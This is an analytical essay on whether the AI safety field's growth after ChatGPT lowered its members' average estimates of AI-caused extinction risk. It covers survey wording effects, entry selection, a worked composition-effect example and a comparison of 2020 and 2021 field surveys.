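# How the growth of AI safety after 2022 affected the field's estimates of extinction risk

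## What p(doom) means and who worked on AI safety before ChatGPT

The AI safety field consists of people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI. Some are alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and others work on policy. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the field had a few hundred members, many of whom had joined because they thought advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control of its future. The field has since grown several times over, as machine-learning academics, company staff and policy specialists have joined.

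People in the field call a person's probability of such a disaster their p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main web forum of the rationalist community (a loose movement of people who want to reason better, many of whom came to it through Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings). It began as something of a dark joke and reached newspapers in 2023. Whether the newcomers lowered the field's average p(doom) depends on what the number measures and whose estimates made up the average before they arrived.

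### The wordings

There is no standard p(doom) question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) used three versions in its survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Others got the same question with a limit of 100 years. The rest gave a probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause such an outcome. No researcher saw more than one version.

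The median answer was 5% for extinction with no deadline, 5% for extinction within a century, and 10% for extinction through loss of control. The last figure should not be higher than the first, because every world in which people lose control of AI and die of it is also one in which AI advances caused human extinction. The means are in the same order, at 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for the general question. With 661 and 1,321 answers respectively, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and Grace and colleagues found much the same gap in 2022. Presumably a question that names a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture. Adding a deadline made little difference, lowering the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%.

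The same researchers also answered a question that asked them to assume that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would exist one day, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, even though assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the risk. Grace and colleagues mention a much more extreme case from Karger and colleagues, whose college-educated respondents gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the question was presented. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave far lower estimates.

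"Disempowerment" is probably the vaguest term in definitions of p(doom). In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The comments they published in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* show that respondents interpreted the question differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time today.

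An exchange below the same survey shows how much this matters for a single person's number. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks literal human extinction is around 25% likely in the three centuries after a takeover. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 9% chance of extinction by that route. Shlegeris's p(doom) is therefore about 35% or about 9%, depending on whether "doom" means takeover or extinction.

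Estimates of p(doom) also depend on what has to go wrong. A question about losing control of AI excludes misuse, such as a dictator using a perfectly obedient system to lock in his rule, while a question about "AI advances" includes it. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which polled safety and governance researchers in August 2020, used the broadest definition. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what was possible. A reader pointed out that this technically covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases, but conceded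 that respondents might not have read the question that way.

One person may give two estimates even for the same event. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern neural-network research, said in a June 2024 Q&A that his own impression was more than 50%, but that his estimate fell to 10–20% when he took other people's views into account.

Who answers can matter more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a public event at Harvard, using the general question from Grace and colleagues almost word for word. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. The Harvard version also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", had respondents choose from bands instead of typing a number, and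 came after more than two further years of AI progress. But rewording the question in the researchers' survey only doubled a median, while the Harvard median was about ten times as high. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are a self-selected group, as were the people in the AI safety field for most of its history.

### The field before November 2022

The mailing list for the August 2020 survey is a fair map of the field. Clarke and colleagues wanted the views of prominent safety and governance researchers, and 135 invitations were enough to cover the leading organisations and a number of independents. The organisations included:

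- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded;
- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom;
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley;
- university centres at Cambridge and Georgetown, and the Mila institute in Montreal;
- several non-profits, among them the Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts and the Partnership on AI;
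- Open Philanthropy, which was a funder first and a research shop second.

OpenAI and DeepMind do not appear on the list, though both companies had safety researchers by then.

Many of these places had close ties to one another and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, which came out of the same movement, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. CHAI opened that same year, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine-learning researchers a technical agenda that they could recognise. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, calls the result a "one-donor field" and reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a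 journalist's account in Transformer, describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. In doing so, they shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is the fullest outside description of the field. They argue that several overlapping communities had merged into one, with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace how this community sustained itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They also note that people who worried mainly about the harms AI does today, such as biased decisions, generally belonged to a separate community called AI ethics. People who took AI's dangers seriously but found talk of extinction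 far-fetched could join that community instead, and those who did were not counted in the safety field's average p(doom).

Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical way into the field. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), finds the forums, becomes convinced that they should devote their career to reducing AI risk, and takes a job at a technology company building language models. The example is presented as hypothetical but close to a real and common path, so it doesn't show how many people followed it.

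First-person accounts partly fit this pattern. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes a writer who had known nobody who took AI risk seriously before joining a local effective altruism group. Members' explanations of the risk didn't convince the writer, who liked the movement but grew anxious that this part of it seemed weird. The writer made excuses for not engaging, such as that the subject was too hard, that they weren't talented enough, or that other things were more important. They then read *Superintelligence*. Later, the writer looked for people who had a machine-learning background before they got into safety, found three, and reports that all three named the book as a deep influence, though one of the people approached objected in the comments that they hadn't mentioned it. Three people are too few to prove much, but the essay shows how a doubter can feel pressure to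 agree or drift away without anyone forcing them out.

At least one alignment researcher has written that they started working on safety before reading *Superintelligence* and disliked MIRI's approach, and took this as a reason to doubt that the field was a monoculture. But researchers who disagree about methods can still agree that the danger is large, and someone who thought it negligible would have had little reason to accept the low pay, the obscurity or their colleagues' skepticism.

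By 2022 recruitment was organised. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes a growing number of university clubs, retreats and workshops that introduced people to existential risk from AI. Many of the organisers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning but did the work because they believed the issue was important. The essay criticises the incentive to get people contributing, with less care about whether the arguments were solid. The students who stay in such a club will mostly be the ones it persuaded.

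*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, treats the two movements together because he sees them as so intertwined. He dates the first wave, "orientation", a little arbitrarily to 2005–2013, when people were working out big ideas at FHI, on LessWrong and on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the second, "mobilization", people tried to act on those ideas. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation, *Superintelligence* was published, and DeepMind's safety team and OpenAI both started. In the third wave, the field began to affect the wider world through the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (whose founder had funded much of this work), ChatGPT, open letters, summits and government AI safety institutes. Ngo gives no starting date for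 this wave, but FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release both happened in November 2022.

Ngo calls this a very stylised history, and at one point tells his audience to take much of what he says about 80% as seriously as he says it. He describes the skills and attitudes that each period called for, but has no data on what members thought the risk was. The scheme is useful for placing November 2022 in that history, but it isn't evidence that estimates changed then.

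### Three claims that need separate evidence

If people joined the field because arguments for a high risk had persuaded them, then its average p(doom) partly reflected an entry filter, meaning anything that makes people with certain estimates more likely to join than others. This filter operated before anyone was surveyed. If later members came for a career, a good research topic or a policy brief that a minister had asked for, the average should fall, even if nobody already in the field revised an estimate and nobody learned anything new about AI. This is a composition effect, in which a group's average changes because its membership has changed. The rival explanation is within-person change, in which the same people revise their estimates.

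The story about newcomers bundles together three claims:

1. People who joined after ChatGPT had different motives from those who joined before.
2. They hold lower estimates of extinction risk.
3. Surveys of the field show the difference.

Two insiders disagree about why people came to AI safety. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by the researcher who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, says that the wider AI research community came round to alignment because its methods proved useful for large language models, and that curiosity and fear of extinction had little to do with it. Ngo expects nearly the opposite. He thinks advances in AI will keep drawing people into the safety camp, starting with the most far-sighted, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by the rest of machine learning and the US government. If he is right, the newcomers also joined because something persuaded them,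 and the filter on who joins may have changed less than the membership has.

People's reasons for joining the field don't determine their estimates either. Someone who joins for the salary can reach a p(doom) of 30% after two years of talking with worried colleagues. People who join out of real concern can have a p(doom) of only 5%, since a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction is reason enough to change jobs. Showing that newcomers hold lower estimates requires asking people for their p(doom) and recording when they joined.

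The claim about surveys is the easiest to get wrong. Two polls taken a few years apart can give different results because one asked about "loss of control" and the other about "AI advances", or because the organisers invited different people. The 2026 summit survey warns that its respondents probably lean towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve attention. Such a poll could miss most of the newcomers, whatever they believe.

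## How selection on entry moves a field's average estimate

Selection on entry can raise a field's average estimate of extinction risk even if nobody turns doubters away. Of the people who hear the case for AI risk, those who settle on an estimate of 2% mostly return to their previous work, while some of those who settle on 70% feel they can't and apply for jobs in AI safety. Employers may then prefer applicants who seem to care, and members who never felt much alarm are more likely to leave for other work. Because people with high estimates are more likely to remain at each step, the field's average ends up above that of everyone who heard the case, even if nobody has revised their estimate since.

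The gap between the mean estimate of those who join and the mean of all the candidates equals the covariance between candidates' estimates and their probability of joining, divided by the average probability of joining. The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. If everyone is equally likely to join, it is zero and the members are a fair sample of the candidates. It is also zero if all the candidates have the same estimate.

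### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A thousand people could join the field, of whom 600 put the risk at 2%, 250 at 10%, 100 at 30% and 50 at 70%. At first, people join only out of conviction. Nobody joins from the 2% group, but 5 people join from the 10% group, 20 from the 30% group and 20 from the 70% group. Then the field starts to offer ordinary careers, and 4% of every group join for the salary or the research, whatever they think of the risk.

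| Estimate of the risk | Candidates | Join from conviction | Join for a career | Field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 10% | 250 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 70% | 50 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| **Mean** | 10.2% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 28.9% |
| **Median** | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| **Lower quartile** | 2% | 30% | 2% | 2% |

The people who joined from conviction have an average estimate of 45.6%, more than four times the candidates' mean. The career entrants have the same mean estimate as the candidates, because the same fraction of every group joined. Their arrival lowers the field's mean by almost 17 points, to 28.9%, without any member changing their estimate.

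The median stays at 30%, because 39 of the 85 members are now below 30% and 22 are above it. But the lower quartile, the estimate that a quarter of the members are at or below, drops from 30% to 2%. Dilution can therefore widen a distribution without moving its median. Anyone who saw only the medians would miss that the field had nearly doubled and had taken in a large group who think the disaster very unlikely.

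The median can also exaggerate a change in estimates. If career entry had taken 6% of each group instead of 4%, the mean would have been 25.4%, which is 3.5 points lower, but the median would have fallen from 30% to 10%. A median stays the same while the middle person belongs to a block of people who give the same answer, and jumps when the middle person falls in a different block. Survey respondents tend to give round numbers, so medians in real surveys probably behave the same way.

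### Splitting a change in the mean

Composition effects and within-person change usually happen at the same time. If nobody leaves the field, a short formula separates them. In this formula, "incumbents" are the people who were already in the field at the time of the earlier survey.

> change in mean = (incumbents' new mean − incumbents' old mean) + newcomers' share × (newcomers' mean − incumbents' new mean)

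The field's new mean is a weighted average of the incumbents' and newcomers' means, so the change in the field's mean equals the change in the incumbents' mean plus the newcomers' share of the field times the gap between the two groups' means. In the worked example, the incumbents' estimates haven't changed, so the first part is zero. Newcomers make up 40 of the 85 members, or 47%, and their mean is 35.4 points below the incumbents'. Multiplying the share by the gap gives −16.6 points, which is the entire fall.

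If frightening news had raised every incumbent's estimate by ten points and the newcomers' estimates had stayed the same, the field's mean would be 34.2%. Two surveys would show a fall of 11 points, even though every incumbent had become more worried. The formula separates this into a rise of 10 points from the incumbents and a fall of about 21 from the newcomers.

The method comes from the economics of firms. An industry's average productivity can rise because its firms improve, or because more productive firms open and less productive ones close. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2014) estimates how much each contributed to productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000. It weights firms by market share, so it includes a term for market share shifting towards the more productive surviving firms. That term drops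 out in a survey that counts every respondent equally.

Melitz and Polanec mainly criticized earlier methods for comparing new firms with a benchmark taken partly or wholly from the start of the period. When productivity is rising, this makes the new firms look too good, because the older firms have also improved since then. Melitz and Polanec found that the error could reach 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years. The same mistake is easy to make with p(doom). If the incumbents have gone from 30% to 50% and the newcomers are at 40%, the newcomers seem to have raised the average, since 40% is more than the old 30%. But they actually lower it, because the field's mean would be 50% without them.

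People do leave, of course, and departures add a third term:

> leavers' old share × (stayers' old mean − leavers' old mean)

The within-person part then covers only the people who stayed, and the formula compares the newcomers with them. Suppose that 10 of the 20 members at 70% burn out and quit before anyone new arrives. The leavers were 22% of the field, and the remaining 35 members average 38.6%, so the mean falls by 7 points even though nobody has joined or revised an estimate. If the 40 career entrants then arrive, the mean falls by another 15 points, to 23.4%.

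Departures are easy to mistake for people changing their minds. A researcher might try to measure how individuals' views changed by comparing the long-standing members in one survey with those in a later one. In this example, the researcher would find a drop from 45.6% to 38.6% and might conclude that long-standing members had become less worried, when the most worried ones had left. Only asking the same individuals twice rules this out, which makes the formula hard to apply to real surveys of the field.

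### When newcomers don't lower the average

The prediction that newcomers lower the average assumes that they were selected less strongly for high risk estimates than the incumbents were, and that they keep the estimates they arrived with.

A field that grows tenfold keeps the same mean estimate if everyone still joins out of conviction, at the old rates and from the same sort of candidates. Growth driven by alarming news about AI may leave the mean unchanged or raise it, because the news changes what candidates believe before they decide whether to join. In the worked example, someone whose estimate rises from 2% to 30% goes from having no chance of joining out of conviction to having a one-in-five chance. Hinton and Bengio are famous cases of researchers who became alarmed late in their careers. If half of a new cohort joined out of conviction and half for a career, the cohort's mean would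 be 27.9%, nearly three times the figure for career entrants alone.

The same news can lower veterans' estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, followed a group of people worried about AI through April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to new attention to the risk from policymakers and the public. An event that draws such attention could bring worried people into the field while reassuring some of the people already there. The veterans' lower estimates might then reduce the field's mean, while the newcomers' estimates keep it from falling as far.

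Newcomers may also come to share their colleagues' views. If the 40 career entrants in the example moved halfway towards the incumbents' views, the field's mean would settle at 37.2% instead of 28.9%, and half of the composition effect would disappear. The experimental evidence suggests that argument alone doesn't bring views together quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions), to read, forecast and debate for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%, even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

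An earlier and larger study had much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paired specialists with superforecasters in 2022. Neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

But these participants were not representative of new recruits. Rosenberg and colleagues had picked them because they disagreed strongly, and after a few weeks they all went back to their own circles. Someone in a first job in AI safety has a less settled opinion, hears one side far more often, and depends on worried colleagues for mentoring and references. The study also offers weak evidence that peers influence people's estimates. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about how their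 own views would change was whether their peers would update. This may be because people assume that surprising new information has come to light when colleagues they trust change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think conformity is probably not the reason. Under either explanation, newcomers' estimates would drift towards those of the people around them.

Employers could also keep the filter in place after the reasons for applying have changed. They wouldn't need to ask for a p(doom), since asking why a candidate wants to work on safety would filter out many of the same people. If employers in the worked example rejected every career applicant whose estimate was 2% and took all the others, 16 of the 40 would get in. Those 16 would average 22.5%, and the field's mean would be 39.5%.

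### The dispute over whether the field selects for worry

The forecaster Nuño Sempere and a number of commenters on the field's forums think the filter is strong. They argue that people who read the AI safety literature tend to have high estimates of extinction risk, and that safety organisations hire largely from these readers, so they end up hiring worried people. One commenter adds that this was the whole aim of Yudkowsky and the others who wrote much of that literature, and that people who have read deeply in machine learning or neuroscience are, in the commenter's experience, more optimistic.

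The size of an entry filter depends on who counts as a candidate for entering the field. Most people have hardly thought about AI causing extinction, so machine-learning researchers could easily be more worried than the public and less worried than regulars on LessWrong. The filter looks enormous when the field is compared with the general public, but some of that is the difference between people who have considered the question and people who haven't.

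The 2022 tournament allows a better comparison because everyone in it had to consider the question. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the specialists put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at about 0.4%. Forum commenters pointed out that 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the specialists were probably not an ordinary sample of people who know about AI. One commenter thought it plausible that nobody with an estimate below 1% would bother to become a safety researcher.

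The same commenter noted that selection affects both groups. A forecaster who came to think that AI was likely to kill everyone might well have quit forecasting to work on AI safety, which would lower the average estimate among the remaining forecasters. This is right in principle, but the effect is small if the comparison group is large. In the worked example, removing the 45 people who join the field out of conviction leaves 955 candidates and lowers the mean estimate only from 10.2% to 8.5%. There are far fewer superforecasters than candidates in that example, so losing a few dozen worried ones could matter more, but it would still take a large exodus to explain a sevenfold gap between medians.

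Some commenters attribute the specialists' high numbers to self-interest, since their jobs and standing depend on the danger being large. Others reply that hardly anyone would choose AI safety to get rich, and that companies building AI have just as good a reason to play the danger down. The self-interest argument would also work against experts on nuclear war or climate change, whatever the truth about those risks. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds it unlikely that the tournament's prizes distorted the answers, because most of them rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and guessing what other participants would say. He concludes that the two groups really do disagree.

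If selection explains the gap, a similar gap should appear among experts on other risks. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the data were meant partly to show whether people who study a particular risk worry about it more than others do. He adds that experts within a domain had strongly correlated beliefs. Specialists were more pessimistic in most of the tournament's risk categories, and Karger and colleagues found the largest difference for long-run threats from AI. This pattern is consistent with an entry filter that operates in several fields and most strongly in AI safety, but also with specialists knowing more about the risks they study.

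Philosophy has a well-studied version of the problem. In the comments on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a reader objected to citing, without a caveat, a survey of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who worked on long-term AI. The reader compared this to using the views of specialists in the philosophy of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) reports that, across several surveys, 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

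De Cruz cautions that the correlation doesn't show which way the causation runs. Her survey of 139 philosophers of religion asked why they chose the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for choosing it. 12.2% had gone from belief to non-belief, and 9.4% had gone the other way. If studying the subject had produced all those theists, more people should have gained a faith than lost one, so most of the surplus of theists probably comes from who enters the field. The evidence is imperfect because the respondents were volunteers describing their own histories, and the survey would have missed anyone who lost their faith and then left the field.

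AI safety has no evidence as good as this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest on the question of knowledge. Only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made people worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and a survey taken at a single time can't separate these explanations. Both could easily be true, and if they are, the field selects for worry and knowledge at the same time.

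### Why selection doesn't make an estimate wrong

In the worked example, 20 people put the risk at 70% and then joined the field. Joining did not make their reasons for that estimate any better or worse, and it had no effect on how likely the disaster was. Selection on entry explains why the members average 45.6% when the candidates average 10.2%, but the true risk could be close to either figure or to neither.

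The filter weakens the argument from consensus. Given how the field's first 45 members joined, it was to be expected that a number like 40 of them would put the risk at 30% or more, even though 85% of the candidates put it at 10% or below. Someone who wants to defer to informed opinion should therefore also find out what people who heard the arguments but didn't join think. Adjusting the estimate all the way back to the candidates' mean could also be a mistake. If people joined because they understood the arguments better than the others did, that mean would give their estimates too little weight.

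Philosophers discuss a related worry about irrelevant influences, which are things that shaped a belief without bearing on whether it is true. De Cruz recalls G. A. Cohen's example of a philosophical distinction that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted and most Harvard students rejected. It seems troubling that their view should depend on where they studied. De Cruz thinks there is often more than one rational response to the same evidence, but that some influences are bad enough to call for a second look, as when a voter discovers that her belief about immigration came from fake news aimed at her. A safety researcher might have a similar worry if joining a different campus group would have led them to an estimate of 5%. But that worry is about how one person formed a belief, and it would be just as serious if the field had no entry filter. The filter matters to an individual's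 estimate mainly when they got it by averaging their colleagues' opinions.

A track record could in principle show whether a selected group is well informed or merely worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This doesn't help much with a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, so their short-run record doesn't test the forecasts that set them apart. They also overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts would be, as might be expected of people who mostly talk to a filtered group. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look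 for confirming evidence more freely when the chance of being embarrassingly wrong is far away, a criticism of the worried forecasters' reasoning that selection alone could not support.

Otherwise the only option is to judge the arguments. Alexander had to do this when both groups in the tournament gave estimates far below his own 33%. He had few complaints about their incentives or statistical skill, and he thought the example of people who ignore vaccine experts should make him wary of ignoring these groups. But he had also read an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. McCluskey noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, and found that many of the others thought recent AI progress was hype. Alexander thought the skeptics' arguments were poor, and he lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%.

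## What surveys found before ChatGPT

Two surveys supply most of the evidence about the AI safety field's estimates before ChatGPT. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran theirs in August 2020, and Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran his in May 2021. Both sets of results were published in June 2021, a week apart. Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Bensinger's gave about 40%, although his question covered fewer ways for things to go wrong. There is little reason to think that the field's p(doom) rose by 17 points in the nine months between the surveys, because differences in the samples and questions account for much of the gap.

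### The questions and the answers

Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) came out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had criticised an analysis that gave some AI disasters a low probability. He asked two questions about how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the misalignment question it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

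Bensinger suggested a standard for "enough" in the research question: imagine a technology that let ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers work on AI safety for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built human-level AI. Respondents were to compare our future with that world's. People who thought that even this effort might fail, or that companies might ignore its results, had reason to give a lower answer to the research question than to the misalignment question.

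He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy passed it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. About 117 people received it and 44 replied. They could enter any probability. The lowest pair of answers he published was 1.9% and 2%, from someone who also put the chance of humans building human-level AI at around 94%. The highest pair was 98% and 96%.

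Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to choose which of 33 values was closest to their probability of "an existential catastrophe due to AI (at any point in time)". They defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

| | Clarke and colleagues | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 2020 | 3–26 May 2021 |
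| Replies | 75 of 135 (56%) | 44 of about 117 (38%) |
| Organisations in both | CHAI, FHI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy | CHAI, FHI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy |
| Organisations in one only | AI Impacts, Center on Long-Term Risk, Future of Life Institute, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Mila, Partnership on AI, centres at Cambridge and Georgetown, independent researchers | OpenAI, recent OpenAI leavers, DeepMind |
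| Answer format | One of 33 listed values | Any probability |
| Mean | 23% | Research 30%, misalignment 40% |
| Median | 10% | Research 20%, misalignment 30% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

Clarke and colleagues asked for the same probability under two other conditions. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. The mean rose to 32% and the median to 25% if nobody aligned with effective altruism, rationalism or longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future matters enormously) did or funded any further work on AI safety or governance. Going by the medians, respondents expected their own community's work to remove more than half of the risk. Someone in the field who answered 10% was therefore already expecting this work to partly succeed, and could still think the problem very serious.

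### How much MIRI explains

Bensinger later broke down the answers to the misalignment question by employer. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%. Those at OpenAI had a mean of about 21% and a median of 26%. All 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had a mean of 27.8% and a median of 26%. The 17 who named no employer had a mean of about 45%. Answers to the research question were split in the same way, with a mean of 70% at MIRI and about 19% among people who named another employer.

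MIRI's staff made up 19% of Bensinger's respondents with a known employer but only 2% of Clarke and colleagues'. The effect of that difference is easy to estimate. Keep the two group means from Bensinger's misalignment question fixed, and change only MIRI's share:

> at Bensinger's share: 5/27 × 80% + 22/27 × 27.8% = 37.5%
>
> at Clarke and colleagues' share: 1/43 × 80% + 42/43 × 27.8% = 29.0%

The mean falls by 8.5 points, half of the 17-point gap between the surveys. This fall comes entirely from changing who is in the sample, because the calculation holds each person's estimate fixed. In a sample of this size, adding or removing four or five very worried people can look like a large shift in opinion.

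The main weakness is that 17 respondents named no employer. If none of them worked at MIRI and their answers are left as they are, reweighting the other 27 lowers the mean of the whole sample from 40% to 35%, a bit under a third of the gap. If their higher mean instead came entirely from unlabelled MIRI staff, five or six of them would have to be from MIRI. Cutting MIRI's share of the full sample to 1 in 43 would then lower the mean by 11 points, nearly two-thirds of the gap. This second case is less likely, because 10 or 11 of the 17 MIRI researchers on Bensinger's list would have to have replied, and the overall response rate was 38%.

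These findings depend on the answers of five MIRI respondents. If one of them had answered 30 points lower, MIRI's mean would drop by six points, but the estimated effect would drop by only one.

MIRI staff account for much less of the gap between the medians. Among Bensinger's respondents known to work elsewhere, the median was still 26%, compared with 10% in the other survey. A few answers near 100% raise a mean but barely affect a median, so something else must also have raised the typical answer.

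Estimates had also differed between groups in an earlier survey. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 550 people with some claim to be AI experts between 2012 and 2014. Those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. An average for "AI experts" would therefore have depended on the share of each group in the sample.

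### What else separated the two surveys

Clarke and colleagues' question got lower answers than Bensinger's misalignment question, even though its definition was broader, since it included misuse. Clarke thought that Bensinger's phrase, a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, probably sounds more likely than his own, "existential catastrophe", although they meant roughly the same thing. He also suspected that some of his respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition.

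Comments on Bensinger's survey support the idea that his phrase was loose. One respondent couldn't tell whether it covered a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still, and gave an answer in between. Another answered 50% to the misalignment question but said the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. A third answered 56%, or 38% if they took the words literally. In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said he would count losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which many people in the field use, requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different answers if they had different thresholds in mind.

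The answer formats differed too. Of the 33 values on Clarke and colleagues' list, 14 were below 10% and two were above 90%, and the middle value was 20%. Bensinger argued that offering so many low options leads respondents to think low answers are normal. The low values also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages to find 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much. A list like this could plausibly lower the median, since someone with only a vague sense that the risk is "low but serious" has many small numbers to choose from. Nobody gave the same people both formats, so the size of any effect is unknown.

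Bensinger warned that respondents knew he worked at MIRI and thought the risk high, and that some had followed the forum argument that led to the survey. They may have leaned towards his view or been influenced by the numbers in that argument. In 2020 there was also some social pressure to give lower numbers. One person who had answered a survey of the field that August, apparently Clarke and colleagues', later recalled feeling odd about putting 65% on things to which they expected reputable colleagues to give 10%. They gave their real number anyway, but others may have lowered theirs.

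Inviting OpenAI staff lowered Bensinger's average, so it does not help explain his higher result. They averaged about 21% on the misalignment question, below the mean for the other non-MIRI respondents. A difference in who chose to reply is a more likely explanation. Clarke and colleagues wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk, and their survey was long. Bensinger wondered whether his two-question survey had attracted busier or less interested people. The 73 people who did not reply made up 62% of those he invited, so their answers could have changed the mean a great deal. If they had averaged 23%, the mean for everyone he contacted would have been 29%.

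The small samples are a bigger problem for the breakdown by employer than for the overall gap. If individual answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of about 30 points, which seems reasonable given that they range from 2% to 98%, the standard error of the difference between the means would be 5.7 points. The 17-point gap is three times that, too large to attribute to chance. But the eight or nine points that remain after the MIRI adjustment are only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

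MIRI's share is the only one of these explanations that we can estimate from the published numbers. My best guess is that loose wording and the list of answers explain the medians, because they would affect typical respondents as well as extreme ones.

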